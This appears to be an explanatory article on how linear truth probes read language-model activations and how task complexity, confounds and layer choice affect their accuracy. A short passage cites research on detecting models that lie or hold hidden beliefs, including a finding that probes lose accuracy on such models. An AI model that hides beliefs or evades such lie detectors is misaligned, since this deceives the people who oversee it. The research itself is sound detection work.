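# How task complexity affects linear truth probes in language models

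## What a truth probe measures

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers in a language model's internal state to estimate whether a piece of text is true. Researchers build these probes because language models produce falsehoods fluently, and readers often have no way to check them. If the internal state separates true from false more reliably than the output does, a probe could flag errors that readers would miss. Most truth probes are linear, which means they compute their score as a weighted sum of those numbers. They do well on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", but it is much less clear how well they do on statements that take several steps to verify.

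### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model uses the most recent token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". When a layer updates the vector for "plays", it can use the vectors for "Mike" and "Trout" but not those for "for" or "the", which come later.

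An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer for one token. In most current models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and truth probes mostly use activations from this stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A twelve-token sentence therefore produces about 1.6 million numbers, of which a probe uses 4,096.

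Researchers usually probe the activation at the final token, because information flows only forward and no earlier activation can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tested this choice causally. They took activations from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada", inserted them one at a time into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and checked whether the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation were among those that caused this shift.

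A model trained to predict the next token may carry information about truth because that information helps it predict. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that text following "The sun orbits the Earth" often corrects the mistake, while text following the true version moves on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model, using training data that grouped true statements with other true ones and false with false. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later came to separate true from false linearly. This is one way the separation could arise, and large models may well develop it in others.

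### Training a probe

A researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each through the model and records the final token's activation at one layer. The researcher then fits a probe, with one weight for each number in the activation, so that true statements score high and false ones low, and tests it on statements held back from the fitting. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 sentences about cities, half of them true, with 1,116 for fitting and 478 for testing, and repeat this at every layer.

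A probe has to be tested on held-out examples because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always classify 1,116 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The choice of statements also matters. Marks and Tegmark sampled the wrong country for each false sentence in proportion to how often that country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, the word "China" at the end of a sentence might have been enough to predict its label.

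The commonest probe is logistic:

p = sigmoid(w · (h − mean))

Here h is the activation, "mean" is the average activation over the training set, and w is the vector of weights. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w, the truth direction, to reduce a penalty that grows when the probe gives a wrong label high probability.

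The difference-in-means probe needs no such adjustment. It replaces w with θ, the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing.

Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation, and a researcher had four labelled statements. Their average activation is (4, 3).

| Case | Label | h | h − mean | Logistic p, w = (1, −1) | Difference-in-means p, θ = (2, 0) |
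|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | (7, 5) | (3, 2) | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| B | true | (3, 1) | (−1, −2) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| C | false | (5, 5) | (1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| D | false | (1, 1) | (−3, −2) | 0.27 | 0.002 |

For case B, the logistic probe's sum is (1 × −1) + (−1 × −2) = 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so it correctly classifies the case as true. The second probe's direction, θ, is the average of the true cases minus the average of the false ones, which is (5, 3) − (3, 3) = (2, 0). Case B then scores (2 × −1) + (0 × −2) = −2, and sigmoid(−2) is 0.12, so the second probe wrongly classifies it as false.

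Marks and Tegmark argue that a logistic probe can miss the direction a researcher wants, even though it looks plainly better on these numbers. The two cases within each label differ by (4, 4) because some property unrelated to truth, perhaps sentence length, shifts both numbers together. Logistic training tilts w to cancel that property, and with no penalty on the size of the weights, the direction of w approaches (1, −1) on this data. If the model represents truth along the first axis alone, θ points along that axis and w is tilted away from it. For new cases drawn from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct θ by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance, a matrix recording how the numbers vary together within each label. With unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups, the corrected direction is the same as the logistic one.

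*The Geometry of Truth* tested the difference-in-means and logistic regression directions by adding each to a model's activations while the model judged false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, difference-in-means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage of difference-in-means may depend a good deal on the model. An early workshop abstract of the paper claimed that difference-in-means probes, which it calls mass-mean probes, also generalise better. The later version says only that they generalise about as well as other probes.

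### Scoring a probe and comparing directions

Accuracy is the share of cases that fall on the right side of a threshold, usually 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses no threshold. It is the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has four true–false pairs. The difference-in-means probe ranks three of them correctly (A above C, A above D and B above D) but puts B below C, so its AUROC is 0.75, although its accuracy is only 50%. The logistic probe has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1.

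Accuracy and AUROC can differ in real data too. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by a model. Using the last layer, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.62, because it labeled about 70% of the sentences true when 48.6% were. Accuracy rose to 0.71 after they used a separate portion of the sentences to set the threshold, at about 0.87. AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether an activation contains information about truth, though using the probe still requires finding a threshold.

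Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their length. It is w · θ divided by the product of the two lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. For (1, −1) and (2, 0) it is 2/(1.41 × 2), or 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 between two trained probes means that they share something. Probes with similar directions can still differ in accuracy. In the example, the two probes have a cosine of 0.71, but their accuracies on the same four cases are 100% and 50%.

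### Statement truth, answer correctness and belief

Statement truth is whether a text given to the model is true, while answer correctness is whether the model's own answer is right. The statement "37 + 15 = 52" is true whichever model processes it. If a researcher asks for 37 + 15 instead, the label depends on the reply, so the label can differ between models or between two attempts by the same model. Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of statements and explicitly exclude question answering. They also exclude compliance with instructions. A model told to answer incorrectly complies when it outputs "Paris is in Egypt", but the sentence is still false.

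Results from probing statements written by researchers may not hold for a model's own answers, partly because the false cases arise differently. A researcher can pair each true statement with a false one about the same subject, so that both are equally hard. A model's wrong answers cluster on hard questions, so a probe could predict them from signs of difficulty alone. The written falsehood "Baghdad is in China" is a random error, while a model's own wrong answer is usually one to which it gave a high probability, which makes implausibility less useful for detecting it.

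Azaria and Mitchell's 245 sentences are a mild test of the change, since the classifier had been trained on statements from elsewhere. Its accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 depending on the layer, compared with averages of 0.64 to 0.71 for the same model on unfamiliar topics. Adjusting the threshold closed most of that gap. But the best layer moved from the 20th to the 28th, so a researcher who had chosen the layer using ready-made statements would have missed the best layer for these sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the move.

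The labels in a truth probe's training set record facts about the world, so a perfect truth probe would disagree with a perfect belief probe wherever the model has absorbed a common misconception. Marks and Tegmark avoid such cases by using simple, uncontroversial sentences, and they accept that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) requires beliefs to be sensitive to new information and to show some logical consistency. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a degree of belief from a model's outputs and finds that, for highly capable models, it helps predict responses to new prompts. All three approaches can work from outputs, without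 a probe.

The safest reading of a good probe score is that a weighted sum of the activation's values recovers information that goes with the label on the kind of text tested. A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer is not necessarily a lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with direct answers from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the answer was uncertain, and confident contradictions were numerous on only one dataset. The paper also notes that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs that the models' written reasoning confirmed. Activation probes that had worked on prompted lying lost much of their accuracy on these models.

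### Where truth probes came from

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained linear probes without labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search. They paired each yes-no question with both answers and recorded the model's activations for each version. They then subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" versions from that group, and did the same for the "No" versions, to remove the trace of the words themselves. They trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that behave like those of a statement and its negation, by minimising (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

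Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels that averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%. The ten datasets included film reviews, news topics and story endings, so "true" often meant that a label such as "positive" was correct for a text.

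Azaria and Mitchell introduced the focus on short factual statements. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so the result did not show whether a weighted sum would be enough. Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that such probes fail on negated statements.

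Marks and Tegmark responded with linear probes and cleaner data. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets, so plausibility alone cannot explain the result. These findings are good evidence of a truth direction shared across simple statements, but they show little about other kinds of statements, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose sentences that their models were very likely to understand.

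### Why complexity matters

Truth probes were originally meant for statements that people cannot easily check. Burns and colleagues warned that if human raters cannot judge whether an output is correct, rewarding outputs that look true may teach a model to produce convincing falsehoods, and that the problem may grow as models enter more complex domains. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) responds to the same concern about unreliable human supervision. The cases that people can label quickly and reliably are mostly easy ones, but they want probes for long calculations or arguments that they cannot check. Anyone who trains a probe on easy cases and relies on it for hard ones is assuming that the truth direction stays the same as statements take more work to evaluate.

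That assumption is hard to test because a case that nobody can label can't be used to check it. Researchers have to substitute statements that require more computation from the model but still have certain labels. Arithmetic is convenient because a program can check "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" immediately, while a model must perform three operations before its final activation can reflect the answer.

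## Choosing a measure of complexity and building the tasks

To test a probe on complex statements, a researcher needs a measure of complexity. This could be the number of operations in a calculation, the depth of a proof, the rarity of a fact, the size of the numbers, a human rating, or how often the model gets the item wrong. These measures often rank the same items differently, so the choice can change what an experiment seems to show.

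### How the measures differ

A statement that takes more steps to check can still be easier. "(3 + 4) − 2 = 5" takes two operations and "4,817 + 3,968 = 8,785" takes one, but most people would find the four-digit sum harder. Similarly, checking that Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Japan takes two retrievals, but a model may do better on that than on the single, rarer fact that Bhiwandi is in India.

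The disagreement arises partly because the measures capture different things. An inferential step is one operation needed to settle a statement, such as a retrieval, a negation, a count or an arithmetic operation. Example difficulty is how hard a particular case is within a task that always requires the same steps. Operation counts and proof depth measure steps, rarity and operand size measure example difficulty, and human ratings and failure rates mix the two.

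*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of difficulty on four question-answering datasets. The measures included school grade, expert rating, question length, number of reasoning steps, and a score based on the probability models gave to the right answer. Models did worse on harder items by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with each other, so each seems to capture some real difficulty that the others miss.

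A plausible measure of complexity can also fail to predict how well a model does. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and compares the easiest quarter of each with the hardest. It ranks addition problems by the smaller operand, so 4,985 + 6 counts as easy. It ranks book authorship questions by the book's number of Goodreads ratings and questions about cities by population. Most of the measures modestly predicted how well the fine-tuned models did, but city population did not. Population is a natural guess at how often a city appears in training text, so it's worth checking that a measure of rarity predicts performance before relying on it.

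Proof depth has a different problem, which is that the stated depth may be wrong. Programs that generate logic problems usually pick a proof of the desired depth and present its premises as the problem, without checking for other proofs. Suppose a problem gives a, along with five implications from "a implies b" to "e implies f", and asks whether f follows. Someone who can only apply one implication at a time must take all five steps. If they can also merge two implications into one, there are 42 minimal proofs, and no step appears in all of them.

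*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) counted the steps that every proof of a problem must contain under a stated set of rules. Depth-5 problems required an average of 4.7 such steps in ProofWriter, a dataset of puzzles about facts and rules, but only 2.1 in FLD×2, another logic dataset. A probe that works on depth-5 problems from FLD×2 may therefore have been tested on only about two necessary steps. In ProverQA, 8% of the easy problems and 54% of the hard ones could be solved with fewer premises than intended, so the intended proofs overstated the work more often for the problems labelled hard.

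A model's failure rate can change even when a task's steps stay the same. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words replaced. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two have plans of equal length with the same number of unavoidable actions. Yet the reported accuracy of models older than OpenAI's o1 fell from as much as 62.6% on Blocksworld to under 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Failure rates also depend on the model. One task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) hides parts of a proof. Most of the ten best models did worse on this task as proofs got longer, but the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 barely changed.

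| Measure | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Number of operations | Does a probe still work when the model has to compute more? |
| Proof depth | Does it still work on longer deductions, if the steps are really necessary? |
| Rarity of the fact | Does it still work when the model may not know the answer? |
| Size of the operands | Does a probe trained on easy cases transfer to harder cases of the same task? |
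| Human rating | Can people train a probe on items they can label and use it on items they can't? |
| Model's failure rate | Are the probe's errors confined to items that the model also gets wrong? |

### The city and arithmetic tasks

Poulis and colleagues measure complexity by the number of operations. They built nine tasks in three groups, with equal numbers of true and false statements in each task. All the examples below are true.

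| Task | What it requires | Example | Statements (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,594 (1,116 / 478) |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 1,594 (1,116 / 478) |
| F2 | Two facts and a conjunction | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Osaka is in Japan. | 1,594 (1,116 / 478) |
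| F3 | A count over 2 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Spain: Madrid, Seville. | 2,000 (1,400 / 600) |
| F4 | A count over 5 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Munich, Cairo, Lyon, Hamburg, Delhi. | 2,000 (1,400 / 600) |
| F5 | Two counts over 6 cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France and 1 in Italy: Lyon, Cairo, Rome, Paris, Delhi, Boston. | 2,000 (1,400 / 600) |
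| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1,000 (700 / 300) |
| A2 | Two arithmetic operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 1,000 (700 / 300) |
| A3 | Three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 1,000 (700 / 300) |

F0 to F2 come from Marks and Tegmark, whose false city sentences name the wrong country. For F4, Poulis and colleagues choose a country at random and count how many of the five cities are in it. A true statement gives that count and a false one gives a different number. They also balance the set across the stated numbers. Otherwise "Exactly 0" might be true more often than "Exactly 4", because few random lists contain four cities from one country. In F5, at least one of the two counts in a false statement is wrong. In the arithmetic tasks, a false answer is the correct one plus or minus a random whole number from 1 to 10.

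All six factual tasks rely on knowing which country a city is in, and all use the same kind of cities. If the counting tasks had used more obscure cities, a lower score could have meant that the model didn't know where they were. A model that can place Munich in F0 should also be able to place it in F4, so a lower score is more likely to come from the negating, combining or counting. Marks and Tegmark had also kept only cities with unique names and more than 500,000 people, in widely recognised countries, which makes missing knowledge less likely.

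The isolation is still imperfect, because a longer list is more likely to include a city the model can't place. If a model can place 97% of the cities, about 14% of five-city lists (1 − 0.97⁵) will include at least one it can't. A researcher can largely avoid this by first asking the model about each city on its own and dropping those it gets wrong.

The arithmetic tasks have a similar weakness, because the results can get larger as the number of steps increases. The operands are whole numbers between 0 and 100 at every level, but the largest product of two operands is 99 × 99 = 9,801, and multiplying by a third 99 gives 970,299. An error of 10 is also much easier to notice in a result of 52 than in one of 970,299, so rough estimation may expose more of the false statements in A1 than in A3. Keeping every intermediate and final result within the same range would fix both problems.

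Poulis and colleagues describe the order of their tasks as intuitive rather than strict, and they apply it only within each group. The design therefore doesn't establish whether F4, which takes five retrievals and a count, is harder than A3, which takes three calculations.

### Flaws that can look like an effect of complexity

The simplest flaw is that more complex statements are also longer. The F0 example above has 7 words and the F5 example has 19, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length. Logic tasks have the same problem. In the benchmark from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the median prompt grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 197 at depth 2, and the number of facts rises from two to nine. A researcher could pad the shorter statements with irrelevant facts, but Juran and colleagues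 warn that added facts can open new routes to the conclusion. It is safer to keep the text almost the same and change how much of it the model has to use.

A second check is whether the task requires the intended step. F3 is supposed to require counting, but "Exactly 2" of two cities means both of them, so the model can check two facts as it would in F2. Poulis and colleagues included F3 to see whether models would use this shortcut, and they suspect that models do, because the probe results for F3 resemble those for F0 to F2. They also tried lists of three, four and five cities, and most of the drop in accuracy came at three. Using at least three cities and a stated count that is neither zero nor the whole list avoids the shortcut.

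Conjunctions allow a less obvious shortcut. Marks and Tegmark make each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that 50% of the full statements are true. A probe that used only the first half would be right about 79% of the time, because it would correctly classify the 50% of statements that are true and the 29% that are false because their first half is false. A researcher can catch this by scoring the probe separately on statements whose first half is true and on statements whose second half is true. A probe that uses only one half will be at chance on one of these two sets.

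In the arithmetic tasks, a model could reject most of the false answers by checking only the last digit. Of the 20 possible errors from −10 to +10, only −10 and +10 leave that digit unchanged. For 37 + 15, a model could compute just 7 + 5 = 12 and reject the 90% of false answers that don't end in 2. Errors of 10, 20 or 30 remove this cue, though their size may make them easier to spot. Mallen and colleagues instead change a randomly chosen digit, which spreads the errors over the whole number. It is probably best to use several kinds of error and report the probe's accuracy on each.

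Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, go further by testing a probe on a kind of error missing from its training data. They insert wrong intermediate answers into arithmetic problems of two to four steps, using five kinds of error, such as adding 1, applying the wrong operator and multiplying by 10. They train the probe on four kinds and test it on the fifth. Each corrupted problem has a correct twin with the same question and number of steps, so a probe can't separate them by difficulty. They also run a check that holds out whole problems, so that near-copies don't appear in both training and test data. They note that the digits, units or length of a wrong value could still reveal it, which is why testing on a new kind of error is useful.

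### True text and probable text

A probe may separate true statements from false ones by detecting how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark report that truth correlates with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement, at 0.85 for affirmative city statements and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary statements. Negation reverses the relationship, giving correlations of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

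This confound is a particular problem in a study of complexity because its strength can change from task to task. In F0 the country comes after the city, so the model can use the city when it assigns a probability to the country. In F4 the stated count comes before the list, so the model assigns a probability to that number before it has processed any of the cities. A probe that had learned text probability rather than truth could therefore do well on F0 and badly on F4, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the added steps had made the truth direction fail.

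One way to separate truth from probability is to include statements for which the two are unrelated or negatively related. A comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* recommends the negated sets for this reason. Another way is to train a comparison probe on likely and unlikely text. Marks and Tegmark did this with 10,000 non-factual passages that end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A simpler check is to compute the AUROC of the log-probability alone on every task. If it falls from task to task along with the probe's AUROC, the added steps may not be the cause of the probe's decline.

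### Label balance at each level of difficulty

A dataset with balanced labels overall can still be badly unbalanced at one level of difficulty. In one dataset from Mallen and colleagues, the task is to judge whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and larger cities are classed as easier. Every item in the easiest quarter is therefore true. A probe that always output "true" would have perfect accuracy there, and a researcher could mistake its lower accuracy on harder items for an effect of difficulty. AUROC can't be computed when every item has the same label, so Mallen and colleagues left this dataset out of their easy-to-hard results.

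Sorting items by a model's failure rate can also unbalance the labels. In the Prolog benchmark, accuracy falls faster with depth for provable queries than for unprovable ones, so a "hard" group chosen by failure rate would probably contain too many provable queries. For probes of answer correctness, the labels are always unbalanced at first, because hard questions by definition produce more wrong answers. In both cases, the researcher should draw equal numbers of each label within every difficulty level, even if this means discarding data.

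### A worked example

A counting set can avoid most of these flaws if the list stays the same length and only the number of cities to be counted changes. Suppose a researcher picks eight cities, three in Germany and five elsewhere, and writes:

"Among the first three cities listed, the number in Germany is two: Munich, Athens, Dortmund, Paris, Beijing, Berlin, Boston, Marseille."

To verify this statement, the model has to recall where three cities are and count the German ones. Changing "three" to "six" doubles the number of cities it has to locate but keeps the number of words the same. The researcher orders the list so that either one or two of the cities to be counted are German, then pairs each order with both "one" and "two" as the stated number.

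| Cities to count | Order of the list | Stated number "one" | Stated number "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | Munich, Athens, Paris, Dortmund, Beijing, Berlin, Boston, Marseille | true | false |
| First 3 | Munich, Athens, Dortmund, Paris, Beijing, Berlin, Boston, Marseille | false | true |
| First 6 | Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Boston, Marseille, Dortmund, Berlin | true | false |
| First 6 | Athens, Munich, Paris, Beijing, Dortmund, Boston, Marseille, Berlin | false | true |

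Each group of eight cities gives four statements, two true and two false, at each of four levels (three, four, five and six cities to count). The 500 groups, drawn from various countries, give 2,000 statements per level, as many as in F4. The researcher trains on 350 groups and tests on the other 150, keeping all versions of a group on the same side of the split, so each level has 1,400 training and 600 test statements.

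Neither the list nor the stated number predicts the label on its own, because every list appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, and "one" and "two" are each true half the time. Counting the whole list doesn't help, because the total is always three. Even a weighted sum of the stated and actual counts has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The true cases are (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the false ones are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so any weighting that raises one true case above the false ones pushes the other below them. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already compared the two numbers.

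A model can still take a shortcut when the statement says "one" and two of the cities are German, because finding those two is enough to refute it, even when there are six to check. Reusing the same lists with "odd" and "even" in place of "one" and "two" would prevent this. Every city would then matter, because changing whether any one of them is in Germany would flip the answer. Models may find odd and even counts harder for unrelated reasons, so it makes sense to run both versions. When there are only three cities to count, they also sit further from the final token. Asking about the last cities instead of the first in half of the statements would balance that out.

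## Measuring accuracy layer by layer as steps are added

The simplest experiment is to train a separate probe for each task at each layer and test it on held-out statements from the same task. Because the training and test statements have the same form, a low score can't come from an unfamiliar topic or wording. Either the activations at that layer carry little linear information about truth, or the researcher didn't have enough data to find it.

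### The procedure

For each task, the researcher fits a logistic probe at every layer as described earlier, training on the same 70% of the statements each time and testing on the other 30%. Plotting test AUROC against layer number gives one curve per task.

Poulis and colleagues trained 288 probes, one for each of their nine tasks at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the same settings for all of them, including a fixed penalty on large weights. That keeps the probes comparable, but a penalty that suits an easy task may be wrong for a hard one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, instead tried eight penalties for each probe, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and chose among them using only the training data.

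### Results on the city and arithmetic tasks

The probes for F0 to F3 (single facts, negations, conjunctions and two-city lists) became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, with the F0 probe reaching that level by layer 4. The arithmetic probes improved much later. At layer 12, the probe for single operations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of only about 0.65, though it did well by layer 25. Poulis and colleagues link this delay to other research suggesting that models compute arithmetic results in their middle and late layers. The probes for F4 and F5, the two tasks that require real counting, also improved late, and the F4 probe's AUROC reached only about 0.8, compared with about 1.0 for F3.

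At layer 25 the F4 probe had an AUROC of 0.82, which is a marked decline but still well above chance. If its scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to about 74% accuracy at the best threshold. Poulis and colleagues write that truth directions "break down" when a statement requires intermediate results, which seems too strong for this part of their evidence.

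In their comparison of three-, four- and five-city lists, mentioned earlier, nearly all of the decline appears at three cities, and the fourth and fifth add very little. This looks more like a change in the kind of computation than a build-up of errors from each extra retrieval, which should have lowered the scores more gradually. With three cities, the model can no longer use the two-city shortcut and has to keep a count and compare it with the stated number.

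The experiment can't separate the effect of counting from that of comparison, because both become necessary at the same point. It would be useful to add statements such as "All of the following cities are in France: Paris, Lyon, Marseille," which list three cities but require no counting. If probes did well on these statements, the length of the list could not be the problem.

Poulis and colleagues report the same boundary in three other models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it. These have 28, 26 and 42 layers respectively, so relative depth is a sensible basis for comparison. Layer 25 of 32 is 78% of the way through, which corresponds to about layer 33 in Gemma-2-9b-it. Because the boundary appears in two model families, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But all four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a more capable model might count three cities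 as easily as these models look up one.

### Why a near-perfect layer can mislead

A probe can score high on the task it was trained on without having found truth. Poulis and colleagues trained the F0 probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated statements of F1. At layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0 (chance is 0.5), so the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time.

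Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this reversal with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as:

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on that topic. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that depends on polarity.

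| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product τp is +1 whenever the named country is the right one, with or without "not", so t_P tracks whether the city is in that country. When Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on topics left out of training, t_P had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, while t_G had an AUROC near 1 on both.

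The formula also shows when a probe should invert. On affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P), and a difference-in-means probe uses this as its weights. On negated statements the same subtraction gives 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated statements therefore exceeds its average score for false ones by:

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

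If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers to negated statements. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on those statements, and if t_P is longer, its predictions are inverted.

Poulis and colleagues measured how the balance between t_P and t_G shifts with depth. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 t_G explained more. Their probes were logistic, but the results follow the same order, with inversion in the early layers and good transfer from the middle ones. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false were first opposite for plain and negated city statements, then at right angles, and finally the same.

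Every statement in F1 contains "not", so a probe trained on F1 can check whether the city and country match and reverse the answer. Its near-perfect in-task score in early layers therefore doesn't show that the model has processed the negation. More generally, a probe can perform a step in the model's place if that step is identical in every training statement. To test the negation itself, a researcher should train and test on an equal mix of F0 and F1 statements. Checking the match alone then gives an AUROC of 0.5, even for a probe that also detects the word "not".

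Researchers disagree about what the failures on negation show. Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several model families and called them universal, but they studied only one layer per model, which was layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions shifts at that layer in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and they argue that the two-direction structure is a temporary stage in the model's processing.

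Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures to weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they too used one fixed layer per model (12 or 13 in the smaller ones). The Llama-3.1-8B probes might well have succeeded on more topics a few layers later, so some of the apparent difference between models may come from the choice of layer.

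### Rules for choosing a layer

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues chose their layers with a variance ratio:

R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

The numerator of R measures how far the average true and false activations lie from the overall average, and the denominator measures the spread within each label. Both are averages over all the numbers in the activation. The researcher computes R at every layer and picks the layer where it is highest.

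The rule is quick because it needs no probe, but it can miss information that a probe would find. In the four-case example that introduced the two kinds of probe, R is only 1/8, even though the logistic probe classifies every case correctly. On Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues found a clear peak for Spanish vocabulary and almost no separation for the other topics. Poulis and colleagues found that R peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen using simple facts may be a poor choice for testing arithmetic.

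Mallen and colleagues use the Earliest Informative Layer, which is the first layer l that satisfies:

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

They measure AUROC on held-out examples from the probe's own training distribution. If no layer qualifies, which happens only when every layer scores below 0.5, they take the middle one. They prefer an early layer because, in their models, probes from middle layers generalised better than those from late layers.

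The threshold is 0.975 if the best AUROC is 1.0, and 0.804 if it is 0.82. On F0 alone, the rule would probably select a layer close to 4, where the probe inverts on negated statements. The rule also becomes unstable when the signal is weak. If the best AUROC is 0.59, the threshold is 0.5855, only 0.0045 lower, and that gap is far smaller than the sampling error.

The data used to choose a layer may matter as much as the rule for choosing it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) chose among 32 layers by held-out accuracy. Using the probe's own reasoning data gave a stable band in the middle of the network, while using a single factual dataset gave noisy results and earlier layers, from 9 to 13.

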